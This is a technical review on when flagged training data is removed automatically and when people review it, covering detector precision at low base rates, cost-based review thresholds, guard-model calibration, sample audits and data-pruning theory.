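# When Flagged Training Data Should Be Removed Automatically and When People Should Check It

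## What a flag means and what can be done with it

A language model learns from a very large collection of text, some of which its developers do not want. The unwanted text may explain how to make weapons, contain abuse, carry the wrong label, or show an assistant behaving in ways a model should not copy. Nobody can read the whole collection, so developers run automatic detectors over it. A detector can be a list of forbidden words, a small trained classifier, or a large language model working from written instructions. A flag is the mark a detector puts on an item that may be harmful, wrong or unwanted, and someone must then decide what to do with the item.

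O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a keyword list and then a classifier to remove biology that might help someone build a weapon from a model's training text. One of the items they removed was a popular-science article from the time of the West African Ebola outbreak. It opens with a credit to a US public-health institute, explains that vaccines and antiviral drugs have brought some viral diseases under control, and introduces a list of the nine deadliest viruses. A short summary follows because the item was a summarising exercise. The item contains no laboratory methods.

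The curator, meaning whoever is in charge of the dataset, has four options. The first is automatic removal, where a rule or score decides whether the article is deleted and no person looks at it. The second is human review, where a person opens the article, sees within a minute that it is a magazine feature, and decides what to do. The third is correction, which means keeping an item but changing its text or label so that a model no longer learns the wrong thing from it. Correction does little for the Ebola article, which has nothing to fix, but it makes an example usable if its only fault is a wrong label. The fourth is to leave the article in place and accept the risk that the flag was right. Some methods combine these options. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the documents that a safety classifier had scored as harmful and had another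 model insert into each a short first-person comment on the values at stake, which is closest to correction.

Whether the flag on the Ebola article was a mistake depends on the purpose of the filter. O'Brien and colleagues were looking for text resembling a set of specialist biology papers, and by that standard a feature on killer viruses looks harmless, though they do not call the flag an error. Some of the filter's other removals were more clearly mistakes, including a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering.

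### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors score each item and flag those that score above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the number of flagged items a good deal. The two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built removed about 2 percent of the documents from the last stage of pretraining with a threshold of 0.5, and about 5 percent with the same classifier and a threshold of 0.0105.

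The table below shows a hypothetical case in which 100 of 100,000 documents are unwanted, and a detector flags 90 percent of the unwanted documents and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of unwanted items in the whole collection, here 0.1 percent. Recall is the share of unwanted items that the detector flags, here 90 percent. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags, and here there are 999. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unwanted, here 90 out of 1,089, or a little over 8 percent. The detector classifies almost 99 percent of all documents correctly, but about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong.

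Nothing is broken. Harmless documents outnumber unwanted ones 999 to 1, so 1 percent of the big group swamps 90 percent of the small one. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting phishing websites, gives the relation in general form. With *R* for recall, *F* for the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that get a flag) and *r* for the base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,r}{R\,r + F\,(1-r)}$$

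The same detector's precision rises to 91 percent in a collection where one document in ten is unwanted. The formula implies that, for rare targets, flags are right more often than wrong only if the false-positive rate is below roughly the base rate times the recall. With the table's figures, that limit is 0.09 percent, which is very hard to meet. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90 percent of attacks and lets 99.9 percent of harmless interactions pass. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, its precision is only 47.4 percent.

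In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the effect on a real financial detector. It scanned a price series for sudden moves and recorded each one as an economic announcement. Official records showed which announcements had taken place. On the Federal Reserve's own meeting dates, where every candidate was genuine, none of the detections was false. On first Fridays of the month, when US payroll figures are usually released, 9 percent were false. On a pool of ordinary business days, where about one candidate in ten was genuine, 81.7 percent were false. Averaging the precision on the first two pools would have predicted 95.5 percent precision on the third, but the actual figure was 18.3 percent.

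That result comes from one crude detector, which accepted over a third of pure noise, on one financial instrument. The problem is general, though, because test sets tend to contain a higher proportion of bad examples than the text developers filter. Nobody can identify the false detections from the detector's output alone; Huang and colleagues could do so only because an independent record existed. The ROC curve, a popular chart of detector quality, can hide the problem because it plots recall against the false-positive rate and leaves out the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier warned in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015) that readers draw the wrong conclusions from ROC curves when harmless items far outnumber bad ones.

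The keyword list behind the Ebola deletion had 98 percent recall and 44 percent precision on its broader test set, where 36 percent of the documents were on target. We can infer little from this about its precision on the training corpus, because the open web has a different base rate and different harmless text. Many of the harmless documents in the test set were biology papers full of listed terms. The list flagged 8.42 percent of the training corpus, so if one document in a hundred were on target, precision could not exceed 12 percent even with perfect recall. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the corpus because labelling enough of it was too hard, but they acknowledge that the false-positive rate is probably high.

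People who build filters often choose to accept low precision. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that removed text about AI in conflict with people, used a keyword list that had to catch all 230 labelled examples of such text and flag less than 10 percent of the training data. There was no requirement for precision, and a list built that way will flag plenty of harmless text. The useful data removed along with the unwanted text is called the collateral loss.

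### Hundreds of millions of documents, or a few thousand examples

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered held about 410 million documents, which is small by current standards. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model whose developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and used automatic rules on spam, length, language and the like to remove 84.6 percent of them. After removing duplicates and adding other sources, they had a training mix of 3.87 billion documents.

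Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses much smaller sets of examples and preference judgments to shape how the model behaves. *DataRx* (2026), a paper on keeping models safe during fine-tuning, cites a method that needs only 1,000 training samples. Minder and colleagues used 300,000 conversations, and the preference set in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) holds 259,784 pairs of answers. Each item probably has more influence at this stage than in pretraining. One explanation in *DataRx* for the effect of small safety sets is that fine-tuning mostly shapes behaviour and adds little knowledge, so a few good examples can change which requests a model answers and which it refuses. If that is right, deleting those few by mistake does more harm than deleting the same number of web pages.

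The difference in size also determines what people can do. In the corpus of 410 million documents, 8.42 percent is about 34.5 million flagged items. Checking them all at one minute each would take about 575,000 hours, or nearly 290 years at 2,000 working hours a year. But the documents average about 1,220 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or around 900 words, and most people need close to four minutes to read that properly, which raises the total to more than 1,000 years. By comparison, the automatic filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors. If detectors flagged the same share of the *Olmo 3* mix, checking the flagged items would take about 2,700 years at one minute each.

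At the same flag rate, the fine-tuning set of 259,784 pairs would have about 21,900 flagged items. Checking them at one minute each would take one person 365 hours, or about nine weeks. A pair of long answers takes more than a minute to judge, so the work may well take six months. An organization could still decide to staff that, unlike a review that would take 290 years. A set of 1,000 examples would have about 84 flagged items, which one person could check in a morning.

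### Reading every flag and reading a sample

At pretraining scale, people can still help by auditing a sample instead of trying to read every flag. They check a random selection of flagged items to judge the filter as a whole. A sample of 1,000 gives the filter's precision to within about three percentage points with 95% confidence, whether it is drawn from 50,000 flagged items or 34.5 million. Reading the sample takes about 17 hours at one minute per item.

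In item review, a person reads the Ebola article and decides whether to keep it. A sample audit would almost certainly not include that article, but it might show that, say, a third of the flags fall on pandemic news. The curator could then raise the threshold or exempt news sites across the whole corpus, and the article would be kept or removed under the new rule without anyone reading it.

Small audits give imprecise estimates. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, a clinician checked 60 items from a largely machine-written corpus and rejected ten, or 16.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 9 to 28 percent. The clinician's verdicts were also used to test automatic judges. A screen based on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash flagged nine of the ten rejected items, but it also flagged 17 of the 50 accepted ones, so about two thirds of its flags were false positives.

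A sample of flagged items also gives no information about what the detector missed. In the table above, 98,911 documents have no flag and ten of them are unwanted. An auditor who drew 1,000 of the unflagged documents at random would have about a nine in ten chance of finding none of the ten. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit could not show how many harmful documents their classifier had missed, because it sampled only flagged ones. The audit covered 975 documents that the classifier had rated "severe", its worst category. On a second check, only 2.7 percent were rated severe again, while 61 percent turned out to be benign, including safety data sheets and lookups of who owns a web domain. The rest fell in between, so the classifier's precision depends on how bad a document has to be to count as harmful.

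The checker in that audit was Claude Opus 4.6, a language model. Using a model as the checker is common, but the wording can hide it, because "review" in technical papers often means that a second model goes over what the first one flagged. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, describes documents "escalated for review" by a classifier, and the accompanying blog post calls this step an "ML classifier-powered review layer". Escalation means passing an uncertain case to a slower and more careful judge, either a better model or a person. Human review always means that a person looks at the item.

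People can also help define the rule before it is applied. In *Olmo 3*, annotators identified which types of document were never intended for the public, so that personal data could be removed from a collection of academic PDFs. A bank statement was one such type, while a conference paper that lists its authors' employers was not. Language models then applied this distinction to each file.

### Where the evidence comes from

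Theory can show when human review is worth its cost and when a model trains as well on less data, but it depends on error rates and costs that someone has to measure. Controlled experiments isolate the effect of a deletion by training otherwise identical models with and without the flagged items, though these models are usually far smaller than the ones most people use. Audits of existing filters show what kinds of text they remove, but not how much the removal harms a model. Studies of annotators test whether people judge items correctly when they check them.

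The longest record of people and machines handling flags together comes from content moderation and fraud departments, which work at full scale and where both wrong flags and missed ones cause real losses. But a customer whose payment is wrongly blocked will usually call the bank to complain, whereas no one will call to report that a document is missing from training data.

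## Theory: when a human look is worth its cost

In the 1950s, C. K. Chow was designing machines at the Burroughs Corporation to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Bad printing made some characters ambiguous, and a machine that had to choose a digit would sometimes record the wrong one. Chow gave the machine the option to reject the character instead. He worked out when it should do so in papers from 1957 and 1970, both reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

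Chow assigned a cost to every outcome, highest for a misread character, lowest for a correct reading, and in between for a rejection. For each possible decision, the machine weights the costs by their probabilities and adds them up, then picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. For problems with only two possible answers, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a rejection at *c*, which must be below 0.5. The machine outputs "no" if the probability of "yes" is below *c*, outputs "yes" if it is above 1 − *c*, and rejects everything in between.

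Human inspection brings diminishing returns. Chow showed in 1970 that, with two possible answers, inspecting the first batch removes at most one error for every two items, and each further batch removes fewer.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection, whatever happens to the character afterwards. This suits an inspector who is always right, a setting theorists call learning to reject. In learning to defer, the person who takes over a case can also be wrong. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) restates Chow's rule for fallible experts, so that the machine hands over a case when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for asking. Decisions about flagged training data need this version, and they must also account for the fact that keeping a harmful document and deleting a good one rarely cause equal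 losses.

### The price of keeping, removing and reviewing

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged item is harmful. Let *a* be the damage if a harmful item stays in the data, *b* the value lost if a good item goes, and *h* the cost of a review. The reviewer misses a share *e*₁ of the harmful items and condemns a share *e*₂ of the good ones. The expected costs of the three choices are:

$$\text{keep: } pa \qquad \text{remove: } (1-p)b \qquad \text{review: } h + p\,e_1 a + (1-p)\,e_2 b$$

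Any unit will do, such as dollars or minutes of staff time, because only the ratios affect the decision. Without a reviewer, the curator should delete an item once *p* exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). With one, setting the cost of review below the cost of keeping gives a lower limit on *p*, and setting it below the cost of removing gives an upper limit:

$$\frac{h + e_2 b}{a(1-e_1) + e_2 b} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{b(1-e_2) - h}{b(1-e_2) + e_1 a}$$

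Without human review, the curator should keep items below this range and delete items above it. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and the reviewer is never wrong, the range runs from *h* to 1 − *h*, as in Chow's rule.

The range can be empty. As *p* rises, the gain from reviewing grows until *p* reaches *b*/(*a* + *b*), where keeping and removing cost the same, and then it shrinks. At that point either unreviewed choice costs *ab*/(*a* + *b*), and a reviewer saves all of it except the share *e*₁ + *e*₂. So review never pays at any *p* unless

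$$h < \frac{ab\,(1-e_1-e_2)}{a+b}$$

The fraction *ab*/(*a* + *b*) is always smaller than both *a* and *b*, so a human look is not worthwhile if its cost exceeds that of the less serious of the two mistakes.

Suppose a harmful item does ten times as much damage as the loss of a good one (*a* = 10, *b* = 1), the effort of a review counts for a tenth as much as the loss of a good item (*h* = 0.1), and the reviewer misjudges one in ten harmful items and one in ten good ones. A person should then check items between the lower limit of 0.2/9.1, or 2.2 percent, and the upper limit of 0.8/1.9, or 42 percent. The other rows of the table each change one thing about this case.

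| Case | Keep unread if *p* is below | Delete unread if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 10, *b* = 1, *h* = 0.1, both error rates 0.1 | 2.2% | 42% |
| Reviewer never wrong | 1% | 90% |
| Both error rates 0.2 | 3.7% | 25% |
| Harm far worse (*a* = 1,000) | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Good item very valuable (*b* = 100) | 53% | 99% |
| Good item nearly worthless (*b* = 0.01) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Reviewer error lowers the upper limit considerably. For an item as likely to be harmful as not, deletion has an expected loss of 0.5. A reviewer who misses one harmful item in ten lets through an expected 0.5 of damage on the same item, so review is no better than deletion even before counting the reviewer's time.

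In the row with *a* = 1,000, a miss does so much damage that the curator should delete anything with more than a 0.8 percent chance of being harmful, without waiting for a second opinion. This contradicts the common intuition that the most dangerous material most needs a person's judgment. Even if eleven out of twelve flags are wrong, flagged items have an average *p* of 8 percent, ten times that limit. The material worth checking is what scores just low enough to escape deletion, and there may be far too much of it to read. Where a good item is very valuable (*b* = 100), as with one of a thousand carefully written fine-tuning conversations, a person should read each flagged item before it is deleted, unless the detector is almost certain that it is harmful.

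An ordinary web page is closer to the last row. Reviewing it is worth at most 0.008 to the curator and costs 0.1, more than twelve times as much. If 0.1 stands for one minute of reading, the reviewer would have to finish in under five seconds for the review to be worthwhile. The value of 0.01 is a guess, but a rough calculation gives something similar. If a developer valued the whole *Olmo 3* training mix of 3.87 billion documents at $100 million, the average document would be worth less than three cents, while a minute of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour costs 33 cents. By the same arithmetic, the curator should delete any such page with more than one chance in a thousand of being harmful. A filter can therefore have low precision and still be set well.

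*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of AI for environmental decisions, compared full automation with sending doubtful cases to a reviewer. When a missed case cost 5 units, review had a slightly higher cost than full automation (0.275 against 0.268). Review reduced the cost by 19.2 percent when a miss cost 10 units, and by 78.4 percent when it cost 100. With a simulated reviewer who made mistakes, the break-even accuracy was about 93 percent, the same as the model's own accuracy on the cases it passed on. A reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time would therefore have made those decisions worse.

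In practice, *a* and *b* are hard to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content moderation system that sets its threshold using monetary costs. The cost of a review is the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate, and the cost of an undetected error is the business lost when customers leave. A curator of training data can calculate *h* in the same way but has no lost business from which to estimate *a* or *b*. It is therefore sensible to try several values and see whether the decision changes. For web pages, it hardly does. If *h* is 0.1 and a page is worth 0.01, no value of *a* justifies reading the page.

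### Scores that are not probabilities

The formulas require *p*, but a detector outputs a score. The score equals *p* only if the detector is calibrated, so that, for example, 30 percent of the items it scores at 0.3 are harmful. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

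*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration error in nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Across 12 benchmarks, the lowest average error for any model was 14.4 percent on users' requests and 11.4 percent on models' replies. Several of the models made most of their predictions with 90 to 100 percent confidence. On requests written to get round a model's safeguards, WildGuard classified very well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8 percent, but its calibration error was 34.9 percent.

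A later comparison, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), found the same split between ranking and calibration. WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of a guard model with a different design. A good ranking is enough for deleting the worst 2 percent of a corpus, but setting a lower limit at a probability of 2 percent and an upper one at 42 percent requires calibrated probabilities.

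Some detectors give almost no scores between zero and one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard model that reasons before it answers with one that only outputs a label. The reasoning model put 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one, so no threshold could pick out its doubtful cases. The label-only model had a calibration error of 4.3 percent, which a one-parameter adjustment reduced to 1.5 percent.

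Even a well-calibrated detector gives wrong probabilities when the base rate changes. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a test set in which half the documents are harmful, then run on a corpus in which 1 percent are. Suppose also that harmful documents look the same in both places, as do harmless ones. A score of 0.5 means even odds of harm in the test set, but in the corpus the odds are 1 to 99, so *p* is 1 percent. In the worked example, the range of *p* in which a person should check an item lies entirely between 1 and 50 percent. The curator would read the score as 50 percent and delete the item without a human check, although the right decision at 1 percent is to keep it without one.

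It can also overwhelm reviewers. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that decides a case itself when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. Its developers set the threshold so that the model would decide 80 percent of cases. Without calibration training, the model decided only 34 to 42 percent of cases at that threshold on three new benchmarks. A team that had planned to review a fifth of the cases would have received around three fifths.

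*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate threshold for each class of item. A curator might, for example, set one threshold for biology and another for abuse. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the decision depends only on which side of each limit the probability falls, so the curator does not need an exact probability for every item. People can label a random sample from each band of scores to show the curator where the harmful share crosses the limits.

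*ShiftGuard* (2026) does something similar for images and adds a statistical guarantee. The method fixes up to 21 candidate thresholds in advance, then uses 250 to 1,000 labelled examples to compute an upper bound on the error rate among the items accepted at each threshold. All the bounds hold at once with 95 percent probability, so the guarantee still applies if a developer picks the most convenient threshold afterwards. It requires future items to come from the same population as the labelled ones, so it no longer applies once a developer adds a new source of text.

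### Too few reviewers, and reviewers who differ

A team with fixed hours cannot review everything that passes the cost test. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies when a small model should pass a case to a larger one. It shows that capping the share of cases passed on has the same effect as raising the cost of passing on each one, and this also holds when the cases go to people. If reviewers have time for 1,000 of 20,000 flagged items, the curator should raise *h* in the formulas until only 1,000 qualify.

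In the worked example, review helps most when *p* is 9 percent, where it lowers the total expected loss from 0.91 to 0.28. At 50 percent, where the detector is least certain, the expected loss is 0.65 with review and only 0.5 with deletion. A team that started by reviewing the most uncertain items would therefore do worse on them than if it had deleted them.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested this with review budgets of 5 to 50 percent of cases. One policy ranked cases by how much a human reader was likely to improve the decision, and another ranked them without considering this. Where many decisions were open to improvement, the first policy won 91 to 100 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. In a control setting, it had no systematic advantage. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that priority for checking language models' answers should depend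 on whether the reviewer can do anything about an error, as well as on its likelihood and seriousness.

Reviewers also fall behind. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) adds a penalty for delay, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for asking an expert depend on how busy the experts are at that moment. Queues matter less for training data than for social media, since a document can wait in a separate file without doing harm. But a document still in the queue when the training run starts is left out, just as if it had been deleted.

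Ranking by the detector's uncertainty also doesn't account for who will do the checking, which is another weakness. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this ranking works if the second judge is equally reliable on every item, but they identify cases where it can fail. It can fail when the second judge is a specialist. A virologist should check the doubtful biology rather than the doubtful computer code, even if the detector is less sure about the code. It can also fail when an item's label is close to arbitrary, because the second judge then does no better than chance either. Popular articles about deadly viruses may come close to this when the filter's purpose is vague, and a clearer rule would then help more than another opinion.

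Learning to defer deals with this by estimating the person's errors as well as the machine's. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose a complication of diabetes. They ranked the images by expected human error minus expected machine error and gave the highest-ranked ones to the algorithm. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5 percent and the algorithm alone about 4 percent. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5 percent, even though the doctors were worse on average. Part of the gain came because doctors no longer had to read the easy images and could give several opinions on the hard ones.

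With several reviewers, the best choice for each item is the judge with the lowest expected loss plus fee, as Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) set out in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. This rule could send every item to the best reviewer. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, avoid this by assigning a whole batch at once, with a limit on how many items each person receives. They tested the method on fraud alerts with simulated analysts. Their model of each reviewer's strengths needs only one reviewer's verdict per past item, a record most review teams could keep.

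### Mistakes that fall on one kind of document

So far every wrongly deleted document has counted as a loss of *b*, no matter how many others were deleted with it. That is a fair approximation when the mistakes are scattered, but a detector's mistakes cluster because they share causes. A keyword list full of virus names will flag virology lectures, pandemic news and writing on the history of medicine throughout the corpus.

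Suppose a corpus has 1,000 topics with 1,000 documents on each, and *n* documents on a topic are worth log(1 + *n*), so each doubling adds about the same value. A filter wrongly deletes 10,000 documents. If the deletions are spread evenly, each topic loses ten documents and the total loss is about one and a half topics' worth. If they remove ten topics entirely, the loss is ten topics' worth, nearly seven times as much. Multiplying 10,000 by a fixed *b* gives the same loss in both cases.

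The logarithm is an assumption, but any curve on which the first documents matter more than the thousandth gives a result in the same direction. Reviewing pages one at a time suits this problem badly. While many pages on the topic remain, each is worth too little to justify a review. The last page left is worth about 700 times as much as the first one deleted, but a reviewer who sees only one page cannot tell which it is. The damage from harmful text may also not add up page by page. If a hundred pages describe the same dangerous method and a model can learn it from any one of them, deleting 99 prevents very little harm.

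In both cases the useful decision is about a kind of document, and auditing a sample can inform it at almost no cost per document. Four hundred reviews at 0.1 each cost 40. Spread over the 34.5 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged, that is about a millionth of a unit per document, far below the 0.01 that an ordinary page is worth. The audit is useful because mistakes cluster, so one exemption can rescue a whole kind of document. If mistakes were scattered randomly, the curator would have nothing to exempt.

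The figure of 400 comes from the standard formula for estimating a share to within a margin *d* with 95 percent confidence:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

Here *q* is the true share. The required sample is largest when *q* = 0.5. With *d* = 0.05, the formula then gives 384, so about 400 items are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points. Checking them at a minute each takes less than seven hours. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many items.

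A random sample of 400 flags can easily miss rare kinds of document. A kind that makes up one flag in a thousand has a 67 percent chance of not appearing in the sample. Sorting the flags by topic or website first and sampling from each group works better. Checking 400 flags from each of ten groups would take about 67 hours.

Four hundred items are also too few to show that a group is safe to keep when the harm is severe. If none of the 400 is harmful, the true share could still be as high as 0.75 percent. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.01, deleting the group is worthwhile if more than 0.1 percent of it is harmful. To rule that out, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 items and find none harmful. This would take 50 hours, which is reasonable for a decision about millions of documents.

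Auditors make mistakes too. If they miss 10 percent of harmful items (*e*₁) and label 10 percent of good ones as harmful (*e*₂), a sample that is 20 percent harmful will appear to be 26 percent harmful. A curator who knows both error rates can correct the estimate by subtracting *e*₂ from the observed share and dividing by 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂. Alternatively, a second auditor can check everything the first labeled as harmful, which is about 100 items for this sample. Language models can do some of the work. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human labels are needed to reach a given precision when a model has also rated the items, but it keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety judgments.

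## Theory and scaling experiments on data pruning

Research on data pruning comes closest to measuring *b*, the value lost when a good item is removed. Data pruning means training on a chosen part of a dataset in the hope of losing little accuracy, or gaining some. Researchers score every example, delete a share of the dataset based on the scores, retrain the model and compare its error rate with that of a model trained on the full dataset. Most of them use labelled photographs, because a small image classifier takes little enough compute to retrain many times.

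### Why the average example adds so little

More training data lowers a model's error, but with steeply diminishing returns. The relation is usually close to a power law, where *P* is the number of examples and *k* and *ν* are constants:

$$\text{error} \approx k\,P^{-\nu}$$

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, point out that reducing an error rate from 3 to 2 percent might take ten times as much data. This matches a power law in which error falls with the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.18. On the same curve, deleting a random 10 percent of the examples would raise the error from 3 percent to about 3.06 percent. They cite a smaller exponent, 0.095, for one large language model.

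The curve describes examples picked at random. If the average example is nearly redundant, a better selection should do as well with far fewer, and Sorscher and colleagues calculated how many fewer for a very simple classifier called a perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the input by the sign of the total, which amounts to drawing a flat boundary through the space of inputs. In their setup, a "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron is trained to recover the teacher's boundary from those examples.

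To rank the examples, they train a probe student briefly and compute each example's margin:

$$m = y\,(\mathbf{J}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Here **x** is the input, *y* is its label (+1 or −1) and **J** is the probe's weights. An example is easy if it has a large margin, meaning it lies far from the probe's boundary on the correct side, and hard if its margin is small or negative, meaning it lies close to the boundary or on the wrong side. A new student then trains on only the hardest or only the easiest examples.

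Keeping hard examples works better when data are abundant, and keeping easy ones when data are scarce. With few examples, the angle of the student's boundary may be far off. Easy examples show roughly which way the boundary should run, while a handful of borderline cases lead the student to overfit. With many examples per weight, the student already gets the rough direction right, so more easy examples are redundant and borderline cases are useful for showing exactly where the boundary lies.

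If the curator also keeps a smaller share of the data as the dataset grows, the error in this model falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. If the share stays fixed, the error soon returns to the same power law as under random selection. Inaccurate scores limit how much pruning can help. When the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24 percent of a very large dataset brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46 percent.

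Tests on photographs supported much of this. When an image classifier was trained on parts of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the better strategy again switched from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones as the starting dataset grew. A model pretrained on a large photo collection did as well after fine-tuning on 10 percent of CIFAR-10 as after fine-tuning on all of it. The gains were modest on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes. Only a few of the ten scores tested could be used to remove about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many uninformative pictures, which may leave less to prune.

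Pruning with every score also made class sizes more unequal, which reduced accuracy, so Sorscher and colleagues added a rule that partly rebalanced the classes. With this rule, a preliminary check found no substantial difference in how pruning affected individual classes. Web text doesn't come with a list of classes, so its curators could miss a similar skew.

### Why heavy pruning by score fails

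One popular score, EL2N, is the average size of a model's error on an example early in training. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares EL2N with random deletion on CIFAR-10. Training on the full dataset gave 95.3 percent accuracy. The last column shows the paper's own method, which mixes in more easy examples as more data is pruned.

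| Share removed | Random deletion | Keep highest EL2N | Hard examples plus easier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 70% | 90.5% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| 80% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 83.7% | 38.7% | 87.1% |

The score outperforms random deletion by about one or two percentage points when up to 70 percent of the data is removed, but does 45 points worse at 90 percent.

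Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, explain the collapse. They consider any method that scores each example separately and keeps the best-scoring share. As the dataset grows, the kept examples converge to their own distribution, and the model that fits it best may not be the one that fits the original best. Adding data does not fix this, because the new examples go through the same selection. Random deletion avoids the problem because a random part of a dataset has the same distribution as the whole. They prove that score-based pruning cannot generally match random deletion when the kept share is small. They count 30 percent or less as small, based on earlier experiments in which random deletion beat most scores at that level.

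The perceptron's exponential curve is consistent with this result because the teacher classifies every example correctly, so it still perfectly fits whichever examples remain after pruning. Real models cannot fit every example at once, and changing the data affects which errors they make. To partly fix this, Ayed and Hayou choose 90 percent of the retained examples by score and 10 percent at random. They do not claim that this reliably beats random deletion.

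Safety filters that remove 2 to 10 percent of a corpus are far outside this regime, but quality filters as strict as the automatic rules behind *Olmo 3* are well within it.

The perceptron theory also assumes that an accurate scoring model is already available. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, drop that assumption and consider a team that can label only part of a dataset. The team trains a first model on some of the labels, then uses its predictions to choose which other examples to label for a second model. A first model trained on too few labels makes poor choices, but using too many leaves few for the examples it picks out. Error was lowest when the first model used an intermediate share of the labels, both in the theory and on chest X-rays from pneumonia patients and healthy people.

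Under this constraint, the advice to keep easy examples when data are scarce can reverse, because the first model is also poor and the examples it rates as easy may only reinforce its mistakes. In some cases, a mixture of very easy and very hard examples did best. A team that labels text to build a detector and also checks the detector's flags has a similar budget to divide, but nobody has worked out the best split.

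Scoring examples one at a time has another weakness, which Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) demonstrate in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* with eight data points. The points form clusters of three, two, two and one, and a model classifies a cluster correctly as long as at least one of its points stays in the training data. The Shapley value, a common measure of each example's contribution, divides a cluster's value equally among its points, so each point in the cluster of three scores a third as much as the lone point. A curator who deletes the lowest-scoring points first will delete all three before any other point. The model can then no longer classify that cluster correctly, although deleting a point from a cluster of two instead of the third point would have left every cluster correctly classified.

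They also found that the best 5 percent of a dataset to keep may not all fall within the best 10 percent, so no single ranking can work for every threshold. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, found that the best examples to keep in small image datasets also depended on how much data was deleted. When they deleted nearly everything, keeping the lowest-scoring examples worked better than keeping the highest-scoring ones, and keeping a random selection worked better than either.

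### Rare examples and memorisation

The long-tail theory explains why one example can matter far more than the average. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs labelled "bird", for instance, show many species from many angles. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so a dataset will contain some of them exactly once. A model can't work out the label of such a singleton from the other examples, and has to memorise it. Feldman measures memorisation as the difference that an example makes to the model's accuracy on that same example:

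$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

Memorising a singleton, the only example of its kind in a dataset of *n* examples, is useful if its subpopulation has a frequency of around one in *n*, because more examples of that kind will probably turn up later. It doesn't help if nothing similar will ever appear again. Nobody can tell from one occurrence which case applies, so a learner must memorise the useless singletons to benefit from the useful ones.

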